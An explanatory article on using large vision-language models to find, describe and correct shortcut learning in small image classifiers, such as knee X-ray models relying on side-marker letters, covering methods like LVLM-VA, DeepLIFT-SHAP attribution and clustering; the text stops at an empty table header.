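# Using large vision-language models to critique small image classifiers and translate their behaviour into language

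## What problem is a vision-language critic meant to solve?

A task-specific classifier is a small image model that sorts pictures into a few classes for one narrow job, such as labelling a knee X-ray "no osteoarthritis" or "moderate osteoarthritis". Radiographers often put an "L" or "R" at the edge of the X-ray to show which leg it is. If most of the training images with a letter happen to come from healthy patients, the classifier can score well by relying on the letter and hardly at all on the joint. Researchers use a vision-language critic to find this kind of mistake, put it into words and help correct it. The critic is a second, much larger model, usually called a large vision-language model (LVLM), that takes images and text together and answers in text.

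Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) built this knee classifier in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*. They deliberately added the tags to 50% of the healthy knees in the training set and 2.5% of the arthritic ones, to imitate a failure that had already happened by accident. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) retrained a type of network that many groups were then proposing for chest X-rays. The COVID-19 images came from journal figures and various websites, and the negative ones from a single American hospital, so the side markers differed in style between the two. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image shifted each image's predicted odds of COVID-19 toward the class its new marker came from, and did so significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. On X-rays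 from other hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

### Why small classifiers are still around

General models can now look at an X-ray and name a disease, but it can still make sense to repair a small classifier instead of replacing it. One reason is that a small classifier can need fewer computing resources. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues, 2026) compared models that classified single cells from colorectal cancer tissue, using patches of only 40 by 40 pixels. A network with 1.89 million parameters, trained from scratch, outperformed three pretrained models, the largest of which had 303 million, and needed far fewer computing resources to run. The comparison favoured the small network because the patches were far smaller than the images the large models were designed for,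 and its advantage appeared only with enough training data.

The argument is weaker on accuracy alone. Raval, Pandit and Upadhyay (2026), in *LLM is Not All You Need*, found that conventional models did best on most of four medical tasks. On a five-class lung task, however, Gemini 2.5 matched a conventional network without any training on the dataset, and Gemini 2.5 is now an old model. Still, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the paper on Google's medical model MedGemma, reports that a task-specific classifier on top of the model's image encoder may do better than asking the model directly. *Classification Performance of General-Purpose Multimodal Large Language Models Across Orthodontic Radiographic Tasks* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on dental X-rays and found that none was consistently best, with no support for using any of them alone.

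The other reason, and the most important for what follows, is that developers can inspect a small classifier. They hold the weights and can compute how the output responds to each part of an image, which a commercial model behind a web interface rarely allows. Habit probably plays a part too, since almost all of the 139 joint-replacement imaging studies in *Deep learning classification models demonstrate high accuracy and clinical potential* used convolutional networks, mostly off the shelf. The drawback is that small classifiers are narrow. *Super-Generalist* (2026) points out that extending a specialist model to a new task often means collecting new annotations and retraining from scratch.

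Making a model larger doesn't solve the tag problem. *RoentMod* describes a tool that adds synthetic signs of one disease to a normal chest X-ray. The existing chest X-ray models tested on these edited images, which included large pretrained ones, predicted higher probabilities of other diseases as well.

### How a shortcut gets in

Radiologists recognise osteoarthritis by a narrowed space between the bones, bone spurs and unusually dense bone. These are core features, meaning those an expert would use to recognise the class. The letter at the edge is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), uses "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious feature. Much of the literature, including Koebler and colleagues, uses "shortcut"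 and "spurious feature" more or less interchangeably.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the classifier is for. The survey's example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The water behind the bird is irrelevant to recognising the bird but central to recognising the habitat, and a computer can't tell from the labelled images alone which task was intended.

The survey distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, from those introduced by data collection, as when one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures. The knee tag is of the second kind, and it could easily arise in real collections. The *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024), for instance, contains 2,647 images with no side marker among many that have one. If the marked and unmarked images came from different clinics with different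 patients, the marker would carry information about disease. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists documented medical cases of such shortcuts. In one, models used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung, but the drain is the treatment, so the patient already has the diagnosis. In another, scanner identity predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly.

Knee researchers have known for a while about the letters that mark left and right on radiographs. In *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning*, Quinsten, Umutlu and colleagues (2022) trained a network to tell left knees from right ones and reached 99.8% accuracy on their internal test images. A network trained for this task could get the answer from the marker alone, so the markers have to be removed from the training images first.

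In Koebler and colleagues' training set, the tag is twenty times as common in images of healthy knees as in images of arthritic ones. If the two classes are equally large, about 95% of tagged images show a healthy knee, and the rule "tag means healthy, no tag means arthritis" labels 74% of the training set correctly without using any information about the knee itself. Training rewards correct labels regardless of how the model arrives at them, so it can reinforce this shortcut.

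The survey gives several reasons why the classifier doesn't learn the core features, even though they would do better than 74%. Networks tend to learn whatever is easiest, and they rely more on the spurious feature when the relevant one is noisier. An "R" looks much the same on every film, but signs of arthritis are hard to read consistently, even for specialists. *Artificial Intelligence Model Assists Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis via Determination of K-L Grade* cites a 2015 study in which the reliability of one person grading the same knees twice ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. Leaving out the mild grades, as Koebler and colleagues did, should reduce that noise somewhat. A network with many parameters can also memorise the images where the "R" gives the wrong answer, so it can fit the training data without learning anything about joints.

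### Averages that hide a failing group

A test set with the same bias as the training set will not reveal any of this. To see the problem, researchers split the test images by class and by whether the shortcut is present, so two classes, with and without a tag, make four groups. The accuracies below are invented, but the group sizes follow the proportions in the knee training set, again with classes of equal size.

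| Group | Images per 1,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, tag | 250 | 99% |
| Healthy, no tag | 250 | 95% |
| Arthritic, no tag | 488 | 96% |
| Arthritic, tag | 12 | 30% |

This classifier is right on about 96% of all 1,000 images because the group on which it fails has only twelve members. Average group accuracy, the mean of the four percentages, gives each group the same weight and comes to 80%, which still does not show that the classifier misses arthritis in seven out of ten tagged patients. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, here 30%.

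Koebler and colleagues' actual knee classifier performed much worse. On 400 test images, spread equally over the four groups, its average group accuracy was 0.59 and its worst-group accuracy was 0.03. The other three groups must have averaged about 0.77. A classifier that had merely failed to learn about knees would be right about half the time, so something in the worst group's images must have led this one to the wrong answer. A skin-lesion classifier in the same paper, which used coloured bandages as a shortcut, scored 0.74 on average and 0.23 on its worst group.

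These measures require someone to suspect the tag already, since otherwise there are no groups to compare. An alternative is to test the classifier at another hospital, which exposed the problem with the COVID-19 networks. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. Their networks could still detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam there, so a classifier that relied on those might pass an outside test for the wrong reasons.

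### What an attribution map shows, and to whom

Developers examine the classifier's behaviour on single images using an attribution map, which gives every pixel a score that estimates how much it raised or lowered the classifier's output for a class. Software usually displays the scores as colours on top of the image, called a heatmap or saliency map. Several formulas can produce the scores, but people interpret them the same way. For example, if the brightest patch on a knee X-ray sits over the "R" in the corner, the classifier is probably using the "R".

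A saliency map shows where the classifier found evidence, but the reader has to work out what mattered there. On an X-ray, a bright patch along the edge of a joint might reflect a bone spur, the width of the gap, or the exposure of the film. Scores also scatter over many pixels, and radiologists aren't trained to decide which of the fainter patches deserve attention.

Koebler and colleagues assume that domain experts often find such maps very difficult to interpret. There is decent evidence that the maps help clinicians less than clinicians believe. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of which used attribution methods. Clinicians generally liked the maps in surveys, but the better-controlled experiments rarely found that they improved diagnosis. In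 one, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised this only to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference. In another, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood the explanations.

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons five kinds of explanation for the same surgical image. The saliency map got the lowest mean satisfaction score, 3.62 out of 5, compared with 4.18 for a map of the model's certainty. However, the displays were mock-ups, and the difference between the saliency map and the next-lowest option was not statistically significant.

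These studies mostly tested whether a heatmap helps a doctor treat the patient at hand, which isn't quite the right test here. A doctor who gets no help with treatment might still notice that a heatmap highlights a letter in the image. But the studies do undermine the idea that a developer can hand over a stack of heatmaps and expect reliable feedback, especially from people who mistakenly feel they understand them.

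### Image-level and class-level feedback

Even if the expert understands the maps, correcting the classifier can take a lot of the expert's time. In 2017 Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez published a way of training a network to be "right for the right reasons". Someone marks the irrelevant region on each image, and training penalises the network for being sensitive to those pixels. Later work let people correct a model's explanations as it learned. The feedback in this line of work is image-level, meaning that it identifies the parts of a single picture the classifier should not have relied on. This feedback is precise but exhausting to produce, especially when only doctors are qualified to give it.

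Another family of methods requires no drawing. These methods rebalance the data so that the classifier is equally accurate on all groups, for example by discarding images until the groups are the same size, or by retraining only the network's last layer on a small balanced set. The annotator only has to mark whether each image contains a tag. This is quicker than drawing, but someone still has to go through the images and know beforehand what to look for. One popular method, Just Train Twice, avoids group labels in training by giving extra weight to images that a first, briefly trained model gets wrong. Koebler and colleagues object that all of these methods are designed for equal accuracy regardless of which features the classifier uses, so an expert learns nothing from them about why the classifier failed.

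A class-level specification is a short description, written once by an expert, of how to recognise a class. The knee task used two, each one sentence long. The one for arthritis mentions narrowed joint spaces, bone spurs, worn cartilage, dense bone and visible deformities. Koebler and colleagues applied these two sentences to 256 training images, and a similar pair to 1,024 training images of skin lesions. The older approach would have required 1,280 hand-drawn masks. The saving is real but slightly smaller than this comparison suggests, because the LVLM's instructions in the knee experiment also stated that the letters "R" and "L" are spurious, so someone had already identified the problem.

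### LVLM-VA

LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment, or LVLM-VA, uses a large model to fill the gap between two sentences and 256 masks. *Towards LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Greisinger and colleagues, 2025) presented a first version at Bi-Align, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The full paper followed as a preprint in December 2025 and appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026). The method translates in two directions. To turn behaviour into language, it groups the positive part of an attribution map into a handful of regions, called clusters, and an LVLM acting as the Critic describes what each cluster covers and assesses whether that belongs to the class. To turn class rules into critiques of individual images, the method includes the expert's specification in the Critic's instructions, and a second model,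 the Judge, reduces the Critic's prose to a yes or no for each cluster. The rejected clusters form a correction mask for that image, and retraining uses these masks much as Ross and colleagues used the hand-drawn ones.

According to Koebler and colleagues, neighbouring methods cover only one of these directions. The hand-drawn masks carry human knowledge into the classifier, but the expert has to interpret explanations and give feedback at the level of pixels. AnomalyGPT, a 2024 system for spotting defects in industrial products, works in the other direction. An LVLM explains the decision in words, but an expert's reply cannot change the model. Zheng, Ye and Zhang, also in 2024, used a captioning model to name the things visible in each image so that software can check how far the classifier's accuracy depends on each of them. This can reveal a possible dependence nobody had thought of, provided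 the captioning model has a word for the feature, but it gives a radiologist no way to describe what an arthritic knee looks like.

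## How is a classifier's attention on one image put into words?

In LVLM-VA, every image the Critic describes requires a call to a large model, so Koebler and colleagues use only 256 of the 1,000 knee X-rays in the training set. Ideally, the classifier would have used the tag in all 256, but such images are hard to find without someone going through the set to mark the tags.

### Choosing the images

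Koebler and colleagues choose images by how certain the classifier is about them. For each image the classifier outputs a probability $p_k$ for every class $k$, and the entropy of the output measures how evenly these probabilities are spread:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With two classes, an output of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06, while one of 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. The method keeps the training images with the lowest entropy, on the reasoning that shortcuts are easier to learn than core features, so the classifier should be most certain on images where it can use one.

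Good experimental evidence supports the first part of this. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets in which each example had a core feature, which pointed to the right class 90% of the time, and a shortcut, which was less reliable but had a much stronger signal. Networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would, even when it was right only 85% of the time, and deeper networks did so more. ResNet-18, a standard image network, showed the same preference when the shortcut was a coloured circle larger than the square that carried the core feature. A hospital tag is small, so any advantage it has as a shortcut more likely comes from its uniform look than from its size.

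These experiments didn't measure certainty, so the step from "easier to learn" to "lower entropy" is Koebler and colleagues' own assumption. An experiment in *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) complicates it. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann trained sets of three networks to sort the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes, with colours that gave the class away. They then tested the networks on zeros, which weren't in the training data. When nearly all the training images had the colour cue, the networks were almost fully confident about the zeros but disagreed with one another about the class. Networks trained without the cue varied much more in their confidence. Training on a shortcut can therefore make a network very certain even about images it has no good way to classify, so a low-entropy image need not contain a shortcut.

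On the knee data, 56% of the lowest-entropy images had a tag, compared with 25% of randomly chosen images and 2% of the highest-entropy ones. In a set of 256 images, that is about 143 with tags, compared with 64 and 5. Selecting the lowest-entropy images therefore gives the Critic more than twice as many tags to find as random selection does, for the same money.

It is weaker evidence that the tag made the classifier certain. If the classifier were simply more certain about healthy knees in general, the low-entropy images would be mostly healthy, and about 50% would have a tag, like the healthy knees in the whole training set. The high-entropy images would be mostly arthritic, and about 2.5% would have one. Both numbers are close to what Koebler and colleagues found. If the tag were the main source of certainty, one might also expect far more than 56% of the low-entropy images to have one,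 because the training set contains roughly 260 tagged images (assuming classes of equal size), enough to fill the whole selection.

### Scoring the pixels

For each chosen image, Koebler and colleagues compute an attribution map with DeepLIFT-SHAP, which divides the classifier's logit for a class among the pixels. The logit is the raw score that the network converts into a probability.

DeepLIFT-SHAP approximates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. If you start with every pixel of an image hidden and reveal them one at a time, each new pixel changes the expected score by an amount that depends on which pixels are already visible. For example, half of a letter "R" might change the score little until the other half appears. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg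 and Lee, 2017) showed that among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions. One of them, local accuracy, is that the contributions add up to the output they explain.

The knee images have 50,176 pixels (224 by 224), which is too many to go through all the orders. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which is much faster. It compares the network's output for the image with its output for a reference image, then works backwards through the network to divide the difference among the pixels that differ. A pixel can get credit even where the gradient is zero, meaning that a tiny change to the pixel would not change the output. This is useful when a signal is so strong that weakening it slightly has no effect.

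DeepLIFT-SHAP repeats the comparison with several references and averages the results. Koebler and colleagues used 25 random training images as references. If $b(x)$ is the logit for image $x$, $\phi_i(x)$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $M$ is the number of pixels, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i(x) = b(x) - \mathbb{E}[b(X)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[b(X)]$ is the average logit, which the 25 references estimate. The documentation of the software, Captum's *DeepLiftShap*, puts the two sides "very close" rather than exactly equal. This additivity is why Koebler and colleagues chose the method. It lets them add up the scores of all the pixels in a region and treat the sum as the region's contribution to the output.

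Additivity guarantees only that the total is correct. To get from Shapley values to DeepLIFT, Lundberg and Lee had to assume that the pixels are independent and the network is linear, and neither assumption holds for a deep network applied to an X-ray. A follow-up paper, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), describes the backward pass as a fast approximation that preserves the total. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that the estimates are biased, so some of the credit may go to the wrong pixels even when the sum is correct.

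### From pixels to clusters

Koebler and colleagues then discard the negative scores, because they think of a shortcut as something that wrongly raises the score of a class. They divide each positive score by the total of the positive scores:

$$a_i = \max(0, \phi_i(x)), \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i}{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_M}$$

The values $p_i$ add up to one, so they form a probability distribution over the pixels. An invented image of four pixels shows how this works.

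| Pixel | Attribution | Positive part | Share of positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bone) | −0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 (joint) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 3 (joint) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30% |
| 4 (tag) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% |

The attributions add up to 0.8, so if the references have an average logit of 0.5, this image has a logit of 1.3. The positive attributions add up to 1.0, and the tag accounts for 60% of that. Dividing by the net difference of 0.8 instead would give the tag 75%, but the three positive pixels would then total 125%.

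Discarding the negative scores could make the clustering ignore a tag on an arthritic knee. The tag presumably lowers the score for arthritis, so a map that explains this score would give the tag a negative attribution. The classifier fails most often on patients with tagged arthritic knees, but the training set has only about a dozen of them, so most of the correction has to come from tagged healthy knees anyway.

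The next step groups the positive effect by its position in the image. In an image of height $H$ and width $W$, the pixel in row $u_i$ and column $v_i$ gets the coordinates

$$z_i = \left(\frac{u_i + \frac{1}{2}}{H},\ \frac{v_i + \frac{1}{2}}{W}\right)$$

which run from 0 to 1 in both directions. Koebler and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture to these points. A Gaussian mixture describes a distribution as several overlapping oval patches, here $J$ of them. Patch $j$ has a centre $\mu_j$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$ that sets its width and tilt, and a weight $\pi_j$, and the weights add up to one. The fit maximises

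$$\sum_i p_i \log f(z_i), \qquad f(z) = \pi_1 g_1(z) + \dots + \pi_J g_J(z)$$

where $g_j$ is the density of a normal distribution with centre $\mu_j$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$. Koebler and colleagues also multiply the sum by $M$, which doesn't change the best fit. Pixels with high positive scores pull the patches towards them, and pixels with a share of zero have no influence. Koebler and colleagues call the procedure Positive Predictive Effect Probabilistic Segmentation via Weighted Gaussian Mixtures, or PPEPS-WGM.

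The fitting alternates between two steps. One step takes the current patches as given and computes how far each pixel belongs to each patch, which statisticians call the responsibility:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j\, g_j(z_i)}{f(z_i)}$$

The other step holds the responsibilities fixed and updates the patches. For the weights, this means maximising $\sum_i \sum_j p_i r_{ij} \log \pi_j$ while keeping their sum at one. The solution makes each $\pi_j$ proportional to $\sum_i p_i r_{ij}$. The responsibilities of each pixel add up to one, and so do the $p_i$, so these sums already add up to one across the patches. They need no rescaling, and therefore

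$$\pi_j = \sum_i p_i\, r_{ij}$$

The right-hand side is the positive effect that belongs to patch $j$, so once the fit has converged, a patch's weight is its share of the total positive effect. Suppose the four-pixel image has two patches, one over the joint and one over the tag. If pixels 2 and 3 belong entirely to the joint patch and pixel 4 to the tag patch, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. If a tenth of pixel 3 belongs to the tag patch instead, the tag patch's weight is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.63.

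Finally, each pixel goes to the patch with the highest responsibility for it, and the pixels that go to the same patch form a cluster. Pixel 3 would go entirely to the joint cluster in both versions of the example, so the share of effect inside a cluster can differ slightly from the patch's weight. Even pixels with no positive attribution get a cluster, so a cluster can be much larger than the part of it that affected the classifier.

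### What the Critic receives

The Critic receives three images: the original X-ray, a map of the clusters in different colours, and an overlay of the clusters on the X-ray, which helps the Critic locate them. It also receives text containing the true class, the expert's description of that class, and instructions to work through the image in steps and say what each cluster covers and whether that is relevant to the class.

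Koebler and colleagues give an example from a third dataset, DecoyMNIST, which consists of handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. In the training set the shade of the square depends on the digit, so a classifier can learn the shade and ignore the digit. Three clusters were enough for this dataset. For an image of a 6, the Critic wrote that the pink cluster "fully covers a decoy square in the top left corner" and called it not relevant. It described the brown cluster as partly covering the lower loop of the 6 and called it relevant. The instructions for this dataset included three examples and mentioned the decoys, which probably contributed to the neat wording.

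The Critic recognises what is in each region, but only the attribution map shows that the classifier used the region. The instructions don't include the weights $\pi_j$, so the Critic can't distinguish a cluster with 60% of the positive effect from one with 2%. This seems like a missed opportunity, because the fitting procedure already produces those numbers and an expert reading the critique would probably want them.

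### How many clusters, and drawn around what?

Someone has to choose the number of clusters in advance. Koebler and colleagues tried four values on the knee images and measured verdict accuracy, which is how often the Critic and Judge correctly rejected a cluster that touched a tag.

| Number of clusters | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.86 |

With too few clusters, one region has to cover both core and spurious features, so neither label is quite right for it. When a skin image was divided into three clusters, two of them each covered parts of both the bandage and the lesion. With seven, the lesion had its own region. Koebler and colleagues warn that too many clusters would break the features into fragments that are hard for the Critic to identify, but their results show no sign of this with up to nine clusters. They chose seven for both medical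 datasets. They tested how the number of clusters affects the Critic's verdicts, but not how it affects the retrained classifier.

A bigger design choice is to cluster by attribution rather than divide the image into the objects visible in it. Yang and colleagues had divided images by object in 2023 with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general tool for outlining objects, and found that it helped a vision-language model locate things. Koebler and colleagues replaced their attribution clusters with SAM's segments and ran the rest of the method on the knee data. Verdict accuracy was 0.87 with both, but after retraining, worst-group accuracy rose by 0.11 with SAM and by 0.16 with the attribution clusters.

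Their explanation is that SAM often put the tag and parts of the knee into the same segment. If the Critic and Judge reject such a segment, the classifier learns to ignore part of the knee along with the tag, and if they accept it, the classifier's reliance on the tag goes uncorrected. The attribution clusters separate the tag from the knee more often, because the effects of the tag and the joint lie in different places. Rejecting a segment can count as a correct verdict even if the segment includes half the joint, which would explain how two methods with the same verdict accuracy led to different classifiers.

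The explanation makes sense, but the difference is uncertain. Across seven runs, the standard deviations were 0.06 for the attribution clusters and 0.04 for SAM, so the ranges overlap. The significance tests compare each method with the original classifier, not the two methods with each other. The worst group has 100 test images, so the gap amounts to about five patients.

Regions made by outlining objects can come with names, unlike position-based clusters. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines the two kinds of map by computing the attribution within each meaningful segment and collecting the results in a table. On two image datasets, these tables revealed shortcuts even when the shortcuts appeared in only a small fraction of the images. But this wouldn't help where the segmentation tool merges the tag with the knee.

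### Showing only the important regions

A coloured overlay can hide the very thing the model is supposed to describe. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, avoid this by blacking out everything the classifier didn't focus on. They start from an attribution map, usually from a method called Grad-CAM, with a value $v_{xy}$ between 0 and 1 at each position. They turn it into a mask and multiply the image by it:

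$$M_{xy} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\alpha(\beta - v_{xy}))}, \qquad A_{xy} = I_{xy} \cdot M_{xy}$$

Here $I$ is the original image and $A$ is the masked one. The number $\beta$ sets the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the cutoff is. With $\alpha = 25$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a pixel with a value of 0.5 keeps 92% of its brightness and one with a value of 0.3 keeps 8%.

A vision-language model receives the masked image and the classifier's predicted label. It describes what is visible, explains how well that matches the label, and gives a score from 0 to 5. A mismatch, such as the label "cat" when no cat is visible, indicates a problem.

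Nguyen and colleagues compared the models' scores with their own on 200 images. The correlation with the human average was 0.54 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.50 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the people's scores correlated with one another at 0.71. Using ordinary heatmaps instead of masked images lowered Gemini's correlation to 0.41 but made almost no difference for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.53. Masking improved the written descriptions more. Human readers accepted 86% of GPT-4o-mini's texts on masked images and 76% on heatmaps, compared with 79% and 54% for Gemini. Both models are old and were cheap even then, so a current model might well do better with heatmaps. Gemini's correlation rose to 0.64 when the threshold $\beta$ was 0.6.

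They also tried to catch a planted shortcut. They trained 31 classifiers to tell cats from dogs, some on normal images and some on images where every cat had a red dot in the top right corner. For each classifier, they ran the method on 20 training images and sorted the results by whether the prediction was right and whether the score was high.

| Prediction | Score | Nguyen and colleagues' label | Normal training | Red-dot training |
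|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | Correct | 71.3% | 50.5% |
| Right | Low | Misunderstood object | 28.7% | 47.1% |
| Wrong | High | Attend to wrong object | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Wrong | Low | Lack of understanding | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy hardly distinguishes the two groups, at 100% and about 98%, but the share of correct answers with low scores does on average. The normally trained classifiers also got low scores on more than a quarter of their correct answers, so a low score on a single image isn't much reason for suspicion. To interpret a classifier's share of low scores, a developer would need a normally trained classifier for comparison, which someone who suspects a hidden shortcut usually doesn't have.

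Nguyen and colleagues tested only detection. They didn't use the scores to correct a classifier or test whether the descriptions would help someone who didn't already know about the red dot to find it. They also asked the model an easier question than the one in LVLM-VA. Checking whether a cat is visible is often enough, but nearly every region of a knee X-ray shows part of a knee, so the model has to judge whether the region contains signs of arthritis. Seeing only fragments could make that harder. LVLM-VA handles hidden detail differently, by supplying the unmarked original along with the overlay. Neither paper compares the two presentations.

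### Naming the classifier's internal features

Clusters and masks both describe where the classifier found evidence, so they can't separate two features in the same place. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) takes its descriptions from inside the network instead.

Convolutional networks contain many filters, each of which responds to some visual pattern. An existing method, concept relevance propagation, traces a prediction back to the filters that contributed most to it. For each filter, it produces a heatmap on the classified image and a set of other images for which the filter was especially relevant. Normally an expert has to work out what those other images have in common. LLEXICORP uses GPT-4o to do this instead. For each filter, GPT-4o first names the pattern using only the other images. It then gets the classified image, the heatmap and the classifier's prediction, and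 explains how the pattern appears in the image and relates to the predicted class. Finally, it condenses these explanations into a summary without looking at the images again.

In Kůr and colleagues' main example, the classifier labels a lizard as an American chameleon with 86% confidence. The summary attributes 41% of the relevance to "lizards", 21% to elongated shapes with distinct edges, 21% to green leaves or stems, 9% to scaly texture and 8% to circular holes. These add up to 100%, so they seem to be shares among the five filters shown, not of the whole decision. The last filter also responded to cassette reels and birdhouse entrances, and GPT-4o identified the feature it detected in this image as the lizard's eye. A description based on position alone would have been "eye", which omits that the filter responds to round openings in general.

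Kůr and colleagues tested the method on eight images with VGG16, a widely used network, and asked 21 volunteers to rate the explanations. The volunteers agreed 78% of the time that the name fitted the pattern, but only 61% of the time that the description identified the highlighted area. Agreement that the explanations were useful was 92% for the most relevant filter and between 56% and 58% for the other four filters. The volunteers agreed 83% of the time that the summaries added nothing that wasn't in the individual explanations, but only a third of the responses rated the summaries more helpful than those explanations.

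These ratings measure whether an explanation seems reasonable to a reader, which could be a problem for finding shortcuts. Like the water behind waterbirds, the leaves around the lizard are a background feature that a classifier could rely on instead of the animal. GPT-4o presented them as support for the prediction because they are the chameleon's natural habitat. It was following its instructions, which include a "contextual association" category for things that often appear alongside the predicted object. Another category covers unrelated features that may indicate a fault in the classifier, but a hospital tag that often appears on healthy knees could plausibly go in either. Kůr and colleagues didn't test this by planting a shortcut, and they didn't remove the leaves to see whether the classifier would still recognise the lizard.

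## How can a model describe a classifier's behaviour across many images?

A critique of one knee X-ray can show that the classifier used the "R" on that film. Before retraining the classifier, a developer needs to know whether it uses such letters in general. Researchers have tried three ways to reach general statements such as "this classifier relies on bandages". They have grouped images that the classifier represents in similar ways and described what each group has in common, compared the images it gets wrong with those it gets right, and had an AI agent propose a statement and test it on new images.

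### Describing groups of similar images

Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, worked with vision transformers. These networks cut an image into small square patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch. Images that the network treats as similar end up with similar numbers, so images with the same shortcut often end up close together. The method uses this to find the shortcut:

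1. Average the numbers over all patches of an image, compress the result to 50 numbers, and sort the images into two clusters. (These are clusters of whole images, not regions within one image as in LVLM-VA.)
2. Keep the 20 images closest to the centre of each cluster.
3. From those images, take the 200 patches that differ most from the patches in the other cluster.
4. Have LLaVA, an open vision-language model, caption each patch in a few words.
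5. Have a language model read the captions and name the most likely shortcut in one sentence.

Step 3 relies on a score for each patch $p$:

$$P(p) = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{other}}|} \sum_{q \in C_{\text{other}}} \lVert K(p) - K(q) \rVert$$

Here $K(p)$ is the patch's key, a vector that the transformer uses to match patches, and $C_{\text{other}}$ is the set of all patches in the other cluster. Bone appears in both clusters of knee images, so a patch of bone has many close matches in the other cluster and gets a low score, while a patch showing a letter that appears almost only in one cluster gets a high score.

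For the knee images with letters, the largest of three language models produced the description "The presence of letters and numbers (e.g., 'L', 'R', '14') in the patches." For skin images with coloured bandages, its description listed circular shapes and colours, particularly blue and yellow. It didn't include the word "bandage", probably because LLaVA received only small pieces of each bandage. Someone who knows the dataset still has to work out that the blue and yellow circles are bandages.

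Kuhn and colleagues tested whether people could identify shortcuts from text alone. Fifty participants read a description of each dataset and one sentence from each of the three language models, then picked the sentence most likely to describe a shortcut. They were right 91.2% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 51.3% of the time because more than one sentence was often correct, according to the supplement to *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*.

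The task was easier than finding a shortcut in practice. The researchers had checked beforehand that the correct feature appeared among the responses. All the sentences came from the cluster that contained the shortcut, so participants didn't have to decide which of the two clusters had the problem, or whether there was a problem at all. The language models' responses don't show this either, because the models were told to find a shortcut and produced one for both clusters. For the second cluster of skin images, one model suggested that the classifier might be relying on the presence of skin.

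### Does the description do any of the work?

In all of Kuhn and colleagues' reported experiments, a statistical rule chose the shortcut cluster, without using the captions. For each cluster $c$, the rule adds three numbers with equal weights and picks the cluster with the highest total:

$$h_c + e^{-b_c} + \left(1 - e^{-n_c}\right)$$

The first number, $h_c$, measures how close the cluster is to containing only one class. The other two, $b_c$ and $n_c$, are Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (0 or 1). $b_c$ is calculated on images of the cluster's majority class and $n_c$ on the rest. If a shortcut defines the cluster, the classifier should be confidently right about the majority and confidently wrong about the minority, so $b_c$ should be low and $n_c$ high.

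For example, the knee validation set had 200 images per class, with tags on about 100 healthy knees and 5 arthritic ones. A cluster of exactly these 105 images has an $h_c$ of about 0.72, while the cluster of untagged images has 0.08. If the classifier gives every tagged image a 95% probability of being healthy, $b_c$ is 0.0025, $n_c$ is 0.90, and the tagged cluster's total is about 2.3. If it gives the correct class a probability of 80% on every untagged image, the other cluster's total is about 1.1.

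The rule always picks a cluster, even if the classifier has no shortcut. A cluster of knees with unmistakable arthritis would also be nearly pure, and the classifier would rightly be confident about it. A description would help a person tell whether the feature is irrelevant.

After the rule picks a cluster, the method compares every patch of a new image with stored examples and deletes the patches that resemble the shortcut. A transformer can process any number of patches, so the rest of the image stays unchanged. The method then retrains only the network's final layer, using images without the deleted patches. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

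| Images | Shortcut | Original | Patches deleted | Patches deleted and last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
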